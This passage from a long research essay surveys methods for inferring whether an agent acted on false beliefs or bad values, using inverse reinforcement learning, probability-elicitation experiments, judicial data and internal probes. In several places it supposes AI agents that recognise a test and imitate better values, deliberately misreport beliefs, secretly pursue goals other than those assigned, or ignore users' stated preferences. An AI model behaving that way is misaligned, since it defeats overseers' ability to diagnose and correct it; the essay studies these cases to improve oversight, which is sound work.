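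Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's route in their own words, and 40 people to explain Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and gave each category a formal counterpart.

| Explanation | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the nearer donut shop was open | Credence that it is open below 0.15 |
| Wrongly believed the noodle shop was open | Credence that it is open above 0.85 |
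| Preferred the farther donut shop | Higher utility for the farther shop |
| Gave in to temptation, or planned to avoid it | Naive or sophisticated discounting |

Few answers fell outside these categories. The researchers then calculated the probability of the observed route given each property. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route, and explanations based on false beliefs or preferences did better than those based on temptation. Temptation explains Alice's route only if she values the café more than the donuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted them.

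In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area, and they saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated explanations based on temptation highest. Because they could rule out ignorance and had evidence about the walker's preferences, a planning error was the natural explanation.

The last experiment gives weaker support. Fifty people saw a walker choose the donut shop on two trips out of three. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker really preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed, with a reported margin of 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. Evans and colleagues also wanted a better standard for judging such models than agreement with human observers.

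### False beliefs about what actions do

A person can know where everything is and still be wrong about what her actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) account for this kind of error in two stages. They first watch someone perform tasks with known goals and look for a world model that would make her actions nearly optimal. They then hold that model fixed while inferring her goals in new tasks.

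If the observer sees only one task, the first stage can fail even though he knows the goal. He may conclude that the person believes every action leads to the best possible state, the same construction that earlier reconciled any goal with any behaviour. That explanation is harder to sustain across several tasks, because the same beliefs have to explain her actions when she is trying to reach different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that she expects each action to have the effect that some available action really has. For example, she may have confused the buttons for left and down, but she doesn't expect either to teleport her.

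In a test on a simulated user with scrambled controls in a grid of 49 squares, the two-stage method learned the right rewards, but a standard method that assumed the user had true beliefs did not. A third method, which estimated the rewards and the false beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm searched 100 versions of the game's physics for those in which their play made the most sense, and a slower game fit best. Software then replaced each player's input with the action that would produce the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point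 scale.

This does not prove that the players had false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics but lack the time or mental resources to plan with it, and so rely on a simplified version. In that case, correcting a player's beliefs would help little, but the assistance would still work.

The method also depends on knowing some of the agent's goals in advance. Researchers can reasonably assume that people who agree to play a landing game want to land, but a company testing an AI agent cannot make a similar assumption about the agent's goals.

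### Learning the errors from data

Listing errors by hand is risky because people make so many kinds. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tried to have a neural network learn how a demonstrator plans. They still had to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone is not enough, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves just like one that minimises the negative of that reward. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the demonstrator's goals in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

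Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators in grids of 14 by 14 squares. One was optimal, three planned badly over time, and two misjudged probabilities, so that they were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a version that made random slips. The researchers then planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaging their results separately for demonstrators with and without slips gives:

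| Observer's model of the demonstrator | No random slips | Random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes it is rational apart from slips | 75% | 85% |
| Learns from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learns, starting from a near-optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learns without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Uses an exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

The network that learned without a near-optimal start recovered almost none of the reward, but it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves correctly, compared with 64% for the network that began near-optimal. The planner and rewards it learned predicted behaviour well in combination but were useless for identifying what the demonstrator wanted.

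Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning people's errors. Their results support this only for demonstrators who made no random slips, since the exact planner did much worse on the others. For the overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, the network that started near-optimal came within about two points of whichever fixed assumption suited the amount of noise. Modelling these demonstrators' false beliefs made little difference because the test mostly required finding the most valuable square, and they usually headed for it anyway.

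### Rare false beliefs

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of work that grew out of the early studies. One developed Bayesian models, which by 2017 had expanded to infer what an agent could perceive as well as what it believed and wanted. The inferred beliefs and desires are easy to read, but somebody has to specify by hand how the agent and its world work. The other line began in 2018 with ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict what agents will do from examples of their behaviour. It needs no such specification, but it is hard to tell which part of it represents a belief. Researchers have also tested language models on written stories about false beliefs, and early successes proved fragile when the stories changed slightly.

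Doering and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of the first two. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, four for each of six activities such as eating or studying. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may believe that some are closed. A neural network uses a pedestrian's past trips to estimate which places the pedestrian likes and which the pedestrian believes are open. A final component predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current route. A user can therefore change the estimated belief, such as by marking a café as closed, and see how the prediction changes.

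Removing the belief component from the full model changed the accuracy of the predicted destination by at most one percentage point, while removing the desire component lowered it substantially. But without the belief component, users could no longer use the network to predict what a pedestrian would do if they believed a certain place was closed, because there was no belief to change.

Beliefs mattered so little to the score because false ones were rare. Each pedestrian believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, with an average of about three. A pedestrian first picks an activity and then a place for it that it believes is open, so a false belief changes the destination only if the pedestrian would otherwise have chosen a place it thinks is closed. If it liked all the places equally, that would happen on about one trip in seven. On the other trips, ignoring beliefs does little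 harm to the network's predictions, and even on a diverted trip the destination becomes clear from the route as the pedestrian gets closer.

False beliefs are also hard to learn to detect because they are rare. The network classified 76% of beliefs correctly, but guessing "open" every time would have scored about 86% without detecting any false beliefs. When Doering and colleagues added pedestrians who thought that up to 12 places were closed, the network got better at detecting false beliefs, and its predictions depended more on them.

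Changing a belief had a small effect. Marking the true destination as closed when the pedestrian was halfway there lowered that destination's predicted probability by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. Replacing the estimated desires shifted the prediction towards the new activity by about 14 to 34 points. In a stricter test, Doering and colleagues made the same changes to the simulated pedestrians themselves, and the network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in only 6% to 22% of cases.

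If a company's AI agents seldom have false beliefs, a monitor that ignores beliefs will predict their actions almost perfectly, and the company could easily conclude from a similar test that the monitor is good enough. But the monitor will still misdiagnose the few deletions that a false belief caused. The company would also lack the labels that Doering and colleagues used to train their network, which were the pedestrians' true beliefs, taken from the simulator. They do not claim that anyone could identify those beliefs from behaviour alone.

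### When the list of errors is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that an observer with the wrong list of errors can become very confident of the wrong goal. In an online essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

Suppose a tourist walks to a café in each of three unfamiliar towns and finds it closed every time. An observer starts out 90% sure that she wants coffee, with a 10% chance that she just wants a walk. He assumes that she knows the opening hours, so if she wanted coffee, she would go to a closed café only 5% of the time, by a slip. If she wanted a walk, she would go to one 50% of the time. Each trip therefore divides the odds on coffee by 10. After three trips, the odds have fallen from 9 to 1 in favour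 to about 111 to 1 against, and the observer is 99% sure that she wants a walk.

Now suppose he assumes a 50% chance in each town that she doesn't know the hours, in which case she goes to the café 95% of the time if she wants coffee. A coffee drinker then goes to a closed café with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as someone who wants a walk. The three trips are no evidence either way, so he remains 90% sure that she wants coffee. Under the first model, further trips would have made him more certain of the wrong conclusion, that she wants a walk.

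Planning errors can mislead an observer in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that also allows hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability. When she finally does the work, the first model treats her whole history as random noise, and its estimate returns to roughly its starting value.

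Observers can also be wrong about which options an agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some of these errors do much more harm than others. At worst, the observer mistakes a person's choice for the worst available option and infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes a folder without knowing that it could archive it, an observer who assumes it knew will conclude that it prefers deleting folders to archiving them.

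A model that predicts behaviour accurately can still have any of these problems. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains that when a model is fitted to predict behaviour, its hidden variables may end up with whatever values improve the predictions. A variable labelled "utility" may therefore not match the person's utility. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys boring jobs is right 99% of the time, and a model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of her plan may do worse.

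### How accurate the model has to be

Defenders of these methods reply that a model of error doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In a note introducing Steinhardt's essay, Rohin Shah argues that an incomplete model of people's errors will still do better than assuming they make none, and that researchers can improve the model as they notice where it fails.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how fast the inferred goal improves as the model does. They first concede that a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the goal. But their proof uses an artificial demonstrator who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. For better-behaved demonstrators, they prove that

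average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the observer's model is from the agent's real behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they match), and c is a positive constant. The proof requires, roughly, that making an option more valuable never leads the agent to abandon it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails even in a simple navigation problem.

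If the observer's only error concerns what the agent believes about its actions, they also show that

D ≤ [2 × |A| × R_max / (1 − γ)²] × Δ

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor and Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the agent believes in and the ones the observer attributes to it. A more accurate account of the agent's beliefs therefore lowers the limit on the error in its inferred goal.

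However, the limit can be very loose. In an example with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a γ of 0.9, the observer might put one outcome's probability one percentage point too high and another's one point too low. Δ is then 0.02 and the limit on D is 16. Guessing at random among the four actions when the agent's choice is fully predictable gives a D of only about 1.4.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In simulated grids and in the spacecraft game, small errors about the demonstrator's beliefs led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the game and found that the inferred goal became more accurate as the model came closer to how these people played.

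This result rests on different assumptions from Skalse and Abate's proof that no error about the agent's transition function is small enough to be safe, which it seems to contradict. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and require a worst-case guarantee. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true reward if the observer had the right model, and their experiments infer only one number, such as the value of the goal square or the position of the landing pad. Their reply is therefore strongest where the observer already knows nearly everything about what the agent might want.

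An agent's error can even help an observer infer its goals, if the observer knows what the error is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so its choice reveals nothing about its preference. An overoptimistic agent underestimates the danger and heads for the reward it likes more. An observer who knows that the agent is overoptimistic can therefore infer its preference from its choice.

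Psychologists have spent decades cataloguing human errors, but Skalse and Abate still doubt that anyone will remove misspecification entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The errors of AI agents have a much shorter record, and human errors may be a poor guide to them. Steinhardt suggests trusting a model's hidden variables only if it predicts well in many different situations, including ones the observer has deliberately altered. For example, an observer who thinks the agent misread the log could predict what it will do once someone tells it the truth.

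## Changing what the agent is told

If an observer thinks an agent acted on a false belief, he can tell it the truth and see whether it behaves differently. Watching the agent handle more folders would not show whether it is mistaken or careless, because both explanations predict the same choices unless the company sets the agent's credence itself.

### A stated probability

Suppose the company tells the agent that a folder has a probability c of being a duplicate, and repeats this for many folders with different values of c. If the agent adopts c as its credence, its choice at each c depends only on its values. By the earlier thresholds, the mistaken agent deletes only if c is above about 0.83, and the careless agent deletes whenever c is above about 0.06. At any value in between, such as 0.5, the mistaken agent keeps the folder and the careless agent deletes it.

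The point at which the agent switches measures its values. An agent that is indifferent at c cares c/(1 − c) times as much about losing an only copy as about clearing out a duplicate. That ratio is 5 for the first agent and about 1/16 for the second. An agent that wanted the work destroyed would delete the folder even if c were 0.

The company can then reconsider the original deletion. If the agent switches at 0.83, its credence in "duplicate" must have been above 0.83 when it deleted the folder, although the evidence supported only 0.1, so it was mistaken. If it switches at 0.06, it is careless and may also have been mistaken, since it would have deleted the folder whether its credence was 0.1 or 0.9.

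The test works despite the product identity because it gives both agents the same credence without changing their values. Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries with stated probabilities do the same, but the choices between them are usually hypothetical. The choices can be real with new folders, because the company can pick a folder at random from a batch of 100 that contains 80 duplicates and truthfully say that c is 0.8.

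### Whether the agent believes it

The experiment assumes that the agent believes what the company tells it. This applies the principle of charity to one belief, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

The agent might instead treat the statement as one more piece of evidence and multiply its existing odds by c/(1 − c). Both agents would then switch at the same c, about 0.36, and the experiment wouldn't separate the readings, for the same reason that ordinary updating doesn't.

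An agent could reasonably respond in this way if it thought that c summarised evidence it hadn't seen. The company should therefore make clear that c already takes account of everything the agent knows.

A stubborn agent would be more misleading. Suppose an agent with ordinary values gives the company's figure about 8% of the weight and its own credence of 0.9 the other 92%. It will delete whenever c is above about 0.06, as a careless agent would, and the company will conclude that the agent's values are bad.

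The company can partly check for this by keeping c fixed and changing the log. An agent that has adopted c will ignore the log, so a change in its behaviour would show that it is still relying on its own judgment. The check would miss an agent that expects every folder to be a duplicate, whatever the log shows. It would also miss one that recognised the test and imitated an agent with better values.

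### A coin toss the agent can accept

The company may do better to tell the agent something it has less reason to doubt. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) describes a woman whose paralysed husband may or may not recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is.

Suppose he joins a drug trial, and she learns that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. She cares which pill he takes only because it may affect whether he recovers. The observer can therefore offer her some bets on the pill that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. Each set pays out in only one state of his health, so it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other. The observer can then combine her choices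 with the 50% figure to work out how likely she thinks he is to recover.

We can adapt this to the folder. The company tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. If it lands heads, a backup tool tries to copy the folder and succeeds 80% of the time. If it lands tails, nothing happens. The agent then bets on the coin, with prizes paid only if the folder is a duplicate.

| | Mistaken agent | Careless agent |
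|---|---|---|
| Credence in "duplicate" after tails | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence in "duplicate" after heads | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Credence in "duplicate" before learning the result | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Credence in heads if the folder is a duplicate | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Credence in heads if it is the only copy | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The mistaken agent thinks the folder was almost certainly a duplicate anyway, so it learns little about the coin from finding that it is one. To the careless agent, a duplicate is a strong sign that the tool ran. Their bets differ accordingly. If r and n are the last two rows of the table, and D is the credence in "duplicate" before learning the result, then

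r × D + n × (1 − D) = 1/2

and the company can solve for D.

The agent only has to accept that the coin is fair, not a figure for a folder it may have inspected itself. The company must still assume that the agent cares how the coin landed only because of its effect on the folder. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) acknowledges that both this approach and the standard one need some assumption that no choice can test. The advantage of this approach is that the observer can choose an assumption that is easy to defend.

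### Judges who misjudge risk

An observer who cannot run experiments may find a substitute in existing records. Judges in New York City decide whether to release people awaiting trial, and are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, may be biased against the defendant, or may have learned something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

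*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) separates mistakes from these other explanations by assuming that some characteristics affect what the judge believes but not what she wants. This assumption is called an exclusion restriction. For example, she may want to be harsher towards defendants of a certain race or age, but a record of missed hearings matters to her only as a sign of risk.

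Among defendants of the same race and age, the judge then weighs the two possible errors, releasing someone who will miss court and detaining someone who would have turned up, in the same way every time. She should release those whose risk she puts below some threshold and detain those above it. If her beliefs are accurate, this means that for any two groups of such defendants, sorted by their records,

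failure rate of those released in one group ≤ threshold ≤ failure rate of those detained in the other

If released defendants with long records miss court more often than detained defendants with clean records would have, the judge has ranked them wrongly. No release threshold can justify this, and private information cannot explain it either, because the inequality holds however much she knows about each person.

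Nobody sees whether detained defendants would have missed court, but the way courts assign cases makes it possible to put an upper limit on how many would have. Within a given court and shift, cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 20 of them miss court. At most 30 of the 100 would have missed court if she had released everyone. If a strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants and 10 miss court, then at most 20 of the 40 she detained would have missed court.

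The test needs both the exclusion restriction and this limit, because if either were missing, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with accurate beliefs. If every characteristic could affect what a judge wants, she might have a different threshold for every kind of defendant. If there were no limit on what detained defendants would have done if released, she might have known exactly which of them would have missed court.

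In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan applies the test to arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges, and the test covers the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 of the cases. Few defendants have exactly the same record, so Rambachan groups them into ten bands of predicted risk, using an algorithm trained on defendants released by other judges. The test then compares the people a judge released from the five highest-risk bands with those she detained from the five lowest-risk bands.

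| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for testing many judges |
|---|---|---|
| None of the defendant's characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The published paper therefore reports that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. Where the data show the direction of the error, these judges react too little to the evidence. They act as if the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants were smaller than it is. The largest errors all involve defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands.

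Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm decide only the cases at these extremes would do at least as well as the judges, however one weighs unnecessary detentions against missed hearings. Letting it decide every case would do worse than the judges under some weightings, partly because the judges may have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

A failed test shows only that either the judge has inaccurate beliefs or the exclusion restriction is false. A judge with accurate beliefs could still fail it if they wanted to punish people for having missed hearings, whatever their present risk. The share is also a lower bound, since a judge can make mistakes that don't produce a detectable misranking.

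One kind of mistake never changes a ranking. A judge who exaggerates every defendant's risk by the same proportion will still rank the defendants correctly and will merely look strict. The same problem arises with the folders. If the company assumed that an edit date affects only what the agent believes, it could detect an agent that reads the log backwards, because that agent would delete recently edited folders and keep the likely duplicates. But the company couldn't use this test to distinguish an agent that expects duplicates everywhere from a careless one, because both would rank the folders correctly.

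### What an agent's record leaves open

The judges' test compares choices across cases. A company deploying an AI system often wants to predict what it will do in a new setting, after watching it in a familiar one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer under favourable assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, the observer can see that utility in the data, and the agent is grounded. Grounding means that, for every decision d, the probabilities the agent assigns to what will follow match the probabilities in the environment:

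P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d))

Here V stands for all the variables the observer can measure, P̂ stands for the agent's beliefs, P stands for the facts, and "do(d)" means that the agent takes decision d. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for an agent that has trained in that environment for a long time.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Success also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the level that 40% of the original patients had naturally.

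Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything the AI has seen and disagree about these new patients.

| | First world model | Second world model |
|---|---|---|
| A works, original patients | 40% | 40% |
| B works, original patients | 60% | 60% |
| A works, patients on the second drug | 20% | 80% |
| B works, patients on the second drug | 80% | 40% |
| Better treatment with the second drug | B | A |

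Suppose the first model is true and the AI has the second. It will choose A and help 20% of the new patients when it could have helped 80%. An observer who assumed that such a well-trained system had the true model might conclude that it didn't care about the new patients.

The observer can still put limits on what the AI believes. Of all the original patients, 20% had the relevant blood pressure and responded to A, and 40% had it and responded to B. The remaining 60% of patients had the other blood pressure level, so the data don't show how they would respond once the drug changed it. The AI may therefore believe that A would work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients on the drug, and B for anywhere from 40% to 100%. In the AI's view, B's advantage over A is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

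The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's minimum advantage is above zero, so he can rule out neither here. He could rule one out if the drug gave patients a blood pressure that was more common among the original patients. Suppose 90% of the original patients had that blood pressure, including 30% of all patients who had it and responded to A, and 80% who had it and responded to B. A could then work for at most 40% of patients on the drug and B for at least 80%, so the AI would have to prefer B.

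The limits loosen as the assumptions do. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, Bellot and colleagues estimate minimum advantages of −0.55 for B and −0.88 for A. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.)

The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the outcome the hospital measures. Suppose that whenever the measured outcome is good, the AI's own goal is met with a probability of at least α. The minimum advantages are then

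B over A: 0.4α − 1

A over B: 0.2α − 1

If α is 0.9, the two limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, α is 0 and both limits are −1, which gives him no information because two success rates can never differ by more than 1. He has seen how often each treatment achieved what the hospital wanted, but not how often either achieved what the AI wanted. The AI's record therefore helps him predict its behaviour only if he already knows something about its goal.

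If the hospital tells the AI only that something about the patients has changed, the limits are again −1, even if the observer knows the AI's goal and the AI is perfectly grounded. This is because the AI could interpret the warning in many different ways. An experimenter who wants an informative response has to say precisely what has changed. The experimenter can also narrow the limits by first checking that the AI is grounded in several environments.

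### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

An observer who knows a competent agent's goal and runs enough experiments can sometimes recover almost everything the agent believes. Levine explains the method with another agent that chooses between two treatments and wants to cure the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent so, and changes α until the agent switches treatments.

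For example, suppose one treatment cures half of all patients, and a second works only on patients whose hidden variable is 1. If the agent switches at an α of 0.625, it must think the second treatment cures 80% of those patients, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

At the point where an agent switches between two options, they have equal expected utility, which gives an equation linking the agent's beliefs to its values. In the folder experiment, the company supplied the probability and solved for the values, whereas here the experimenter knows the values and solves for a belief.

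Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem based on this method. They assume that the agent is told of each change to its environment and responds almost optimally. An observer can combine changes in different proportions, find the points where the agent switches its decision, and use them to recover an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the agent's utility. The model is exact if the agent always responds optimally. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility.

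*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The proof varies the agent's goal and keeps the environment fixed. For example, an experimenter might let the agent choose between two goals, one met if an action leads to a given outcome in at most 7 of 10 attempts and the other if it does so in more than 7. The agent's choice shows which it treats as more likely. By repeating this with different thresholds, the experimenter can estimate the probability of the outcome.

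They consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.5, n is 201 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.05. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as an optimal agent would, δ is 0.75 and the error is at most 0.1. An agent that can pursue long sequences of goals must therefore have an accurate world model, even if it often fails.

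The method also worked in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, although the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about its world model, however well it performs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state of the environment. The extended result requires agents to succeed only at simpler goals.

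The procedure in these theorems recovers how the world really works because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world across enough goals, which an agent with badly wrong beliefs about its actions would not do. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent instead chooses almost as well as possible according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including any mistakes in it.

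In the folder example, the company could give the agent many tasks on test disks and infer from its choices what it thinks deletion does. But the company would have to be sure that the agent was really pursuing those tasks. If the company asked for a tidy disk and the agent secretly wanted a wiped one, the agent would delete everything, and the company would wrongly infer that the agent believes deletion tidies the disk.

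Richens and colleagues present an agent's world model, goal and policy as the corners of a triangle, where knowing two helps to determine the third. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to find the world model. Levine notes that an observer who knows only the policy cannot recover both the goal and the world model without further assumptions.

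### Whether language models accept what they are told

All these experiments require the agent to accept a probability or a goal from the experimenter. Researchers have begun to measure how much language models do this.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) kept the evidence fixed and varied the stated payoffs. Models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each area had 500 cases, and a model answered 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision under particular instructions.

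Smolin and Wilder worded the same instruction in three ways. They might tell a model to act if the probability was above 20%, say that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that won four points or lost one. An agent that maximised its expected score would switch to acting at 20% in all three versions. They then estimated the probability at which each model switched.

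GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, came closest to switching at the instructed thresholds. The weaker models often switched at other probabilities, which depended on the wording. For example, they often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet. An observer who inferred such a model's values from its switching point would therefore infer different values from different wordings. For the most capable models, however, a single number for each case, which we can interpret as a credence, predicted most of the answers well.

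A model can follow an instruction in a test without adopting the goal behind it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of those the user specified. A company that assumes a model has adopted its assigned goal may therefore attribute behavior to false beliefs when it actually comes from the model's own preferences.

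Another approach is to ask the model what it believes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks a model for probabilities and then infers from its decisions how bad it considers each kind of error. This works only if the stated probabilities guide the decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether they do, without assuming anything specific about what the model wants. A model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition, and in a separate conversation it chooses to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

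If the stated probability is the model's real credence, it should reflect everything the model knows about the patient's condition. Once we know that probability, the model's decision should provide no further information about whether the patient is ill. The model should also diagnose the condition more often as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues, like Rambachan, need an exclusion restriction. The model's values may depend on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, but not directly on the symptoms. Otherwise, we could explain any data by assuming that the model preferred whatever it did for each set of symptoms.

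In tests of four model configurations on four diagnostic tasks, all 16 combinations failed the first requirement. The models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out. The gap was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where adding the decision improved predictions of the patient's condition by about 5% or 6% on average, compared with about 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Only one combination clearly violated the second requirement.

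A model that met both requirements might still not hold the beliefs it reported. Yamin and colleagues explain that meeting the requirements shows only that a nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same decisions. A sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still meet both requirements.

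## Looking inside the system, and what recent AI incidents show

A model that misreports its beliefs could still pass every test in the previous section, so researchers have also looked for evidence inside models. An AI model is easier to examine than a brain because its developer can record all of its internal activity, alter that activity, and rerun the model from any point. Whether this could settle what a model believes and wants depends partly on what beliefs and desires are.

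### Inner causes or patterns of behaviour

Realists hold that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause what an agent does. Lewis's comparison with the calculator's register suggests that he was a realist. On his view, some state of the agent that deleted the folder played the role of a belief about duplicates, and an observer with good enough instruments might find it. But the state counts as that belief because of what it typically does in agents of that kind, so the observer would have to learn from behaviour which states play which roles before he could read beliefs or desires from them.

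Interpretivists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that an agent's beliefs and desires depend on the pattern in its behaviour. Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperatures. Dennett allowed that two interpretations might predict someone equally well, with no deeper fact making one of them right. Smith and colleagues, who largely follow Dennett, give the example of someone who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. They think an explicit inner representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary.

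Realists and interpretivists can agree that there is a fact about whether the mistaken agent or the careless agent deleted the folder, because the two agents behave differently once they accept a probability from the company. An interpretivist can also use internal evidence to predict what the agent would do in untried situations. The two views disagree only about interpretations that predict the same behavior in every possible situation. A realist can still hope to find out which of these is correct by looking inside the agent, while an interpretivist may conclude that no further fact settles the question.

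Stuart Armstrong argues that dividing an agent into a planner and a reward function is a stance an observer takes for a purpose, such as helping the agent. If he is right, even a complete description of the agent's internal workings would not be enough to settle what it wants. Suppose an inspection shows that the agent deletes old folders out of habit, without checking them. The observer still has to decide whether to count the habit as a preference for tidiness or as a lapse.

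### What internal evidence could add

Looking inside could settle the case of Alice, the poker player whose call fitted both a wish to win and a wish to lose. An observer who could watch her calculation would see whether it used the cards or Bob's betting, and could tell from that which wish she had.

A neural network's calculations do not come with such clear labels. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The Othello experiment described earlier used probes to read the state of the board.

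Suppose the company trains a probe that reads "duplicate" for 90% of the folders its agent believes are duplicates, and for 20% of those it believes are only copies. When the agent deletes the disputed folder, the probe reads "only copy". A mistaken agent would produce that reading 10% of the time and a careless agent 80% of the time, so the reading shifts the odds towards carelessness by a factor of 8, whereas the deletion alone did not shift them.

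It is hard to tell how accurate the probe is, because the company knows which folders are duplicates but not which ones the agent believes are duplicates. It could train the probe on easy cases, where the agent is unlikely to be wrong, but it would then have to assume that the probe also works in hard cases, where the agent might be wrong.

A probe may also detect information that the network contains but does not use. Researchers check for this by changing the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In the Othello work, they altered the model's internal representation of a square, and its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The company could similarly set the agent's internal estimate that a folder is a duplicate to 0.5 and see whether the agent deletes the folder. This repeats the stated-probability experiment, but the agent does not have to trust the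 experimenter.

However, the company has to assume that it changed only a belief. An agent that only has to choose between keeping and deleting a folder can use the product of its credences and utilities without representing each separately. Training might therefore give it a single internal quantity that means something like "worth deleting", and a probe for "duplicate" could detect that quantity instead. Raising that quantity would make either agent delete the folder. An agent is more likely to have a separate representation of whether a folder is a duplicate if it uses that fact for several tasks, such as telling users which of their folders are duplicates.

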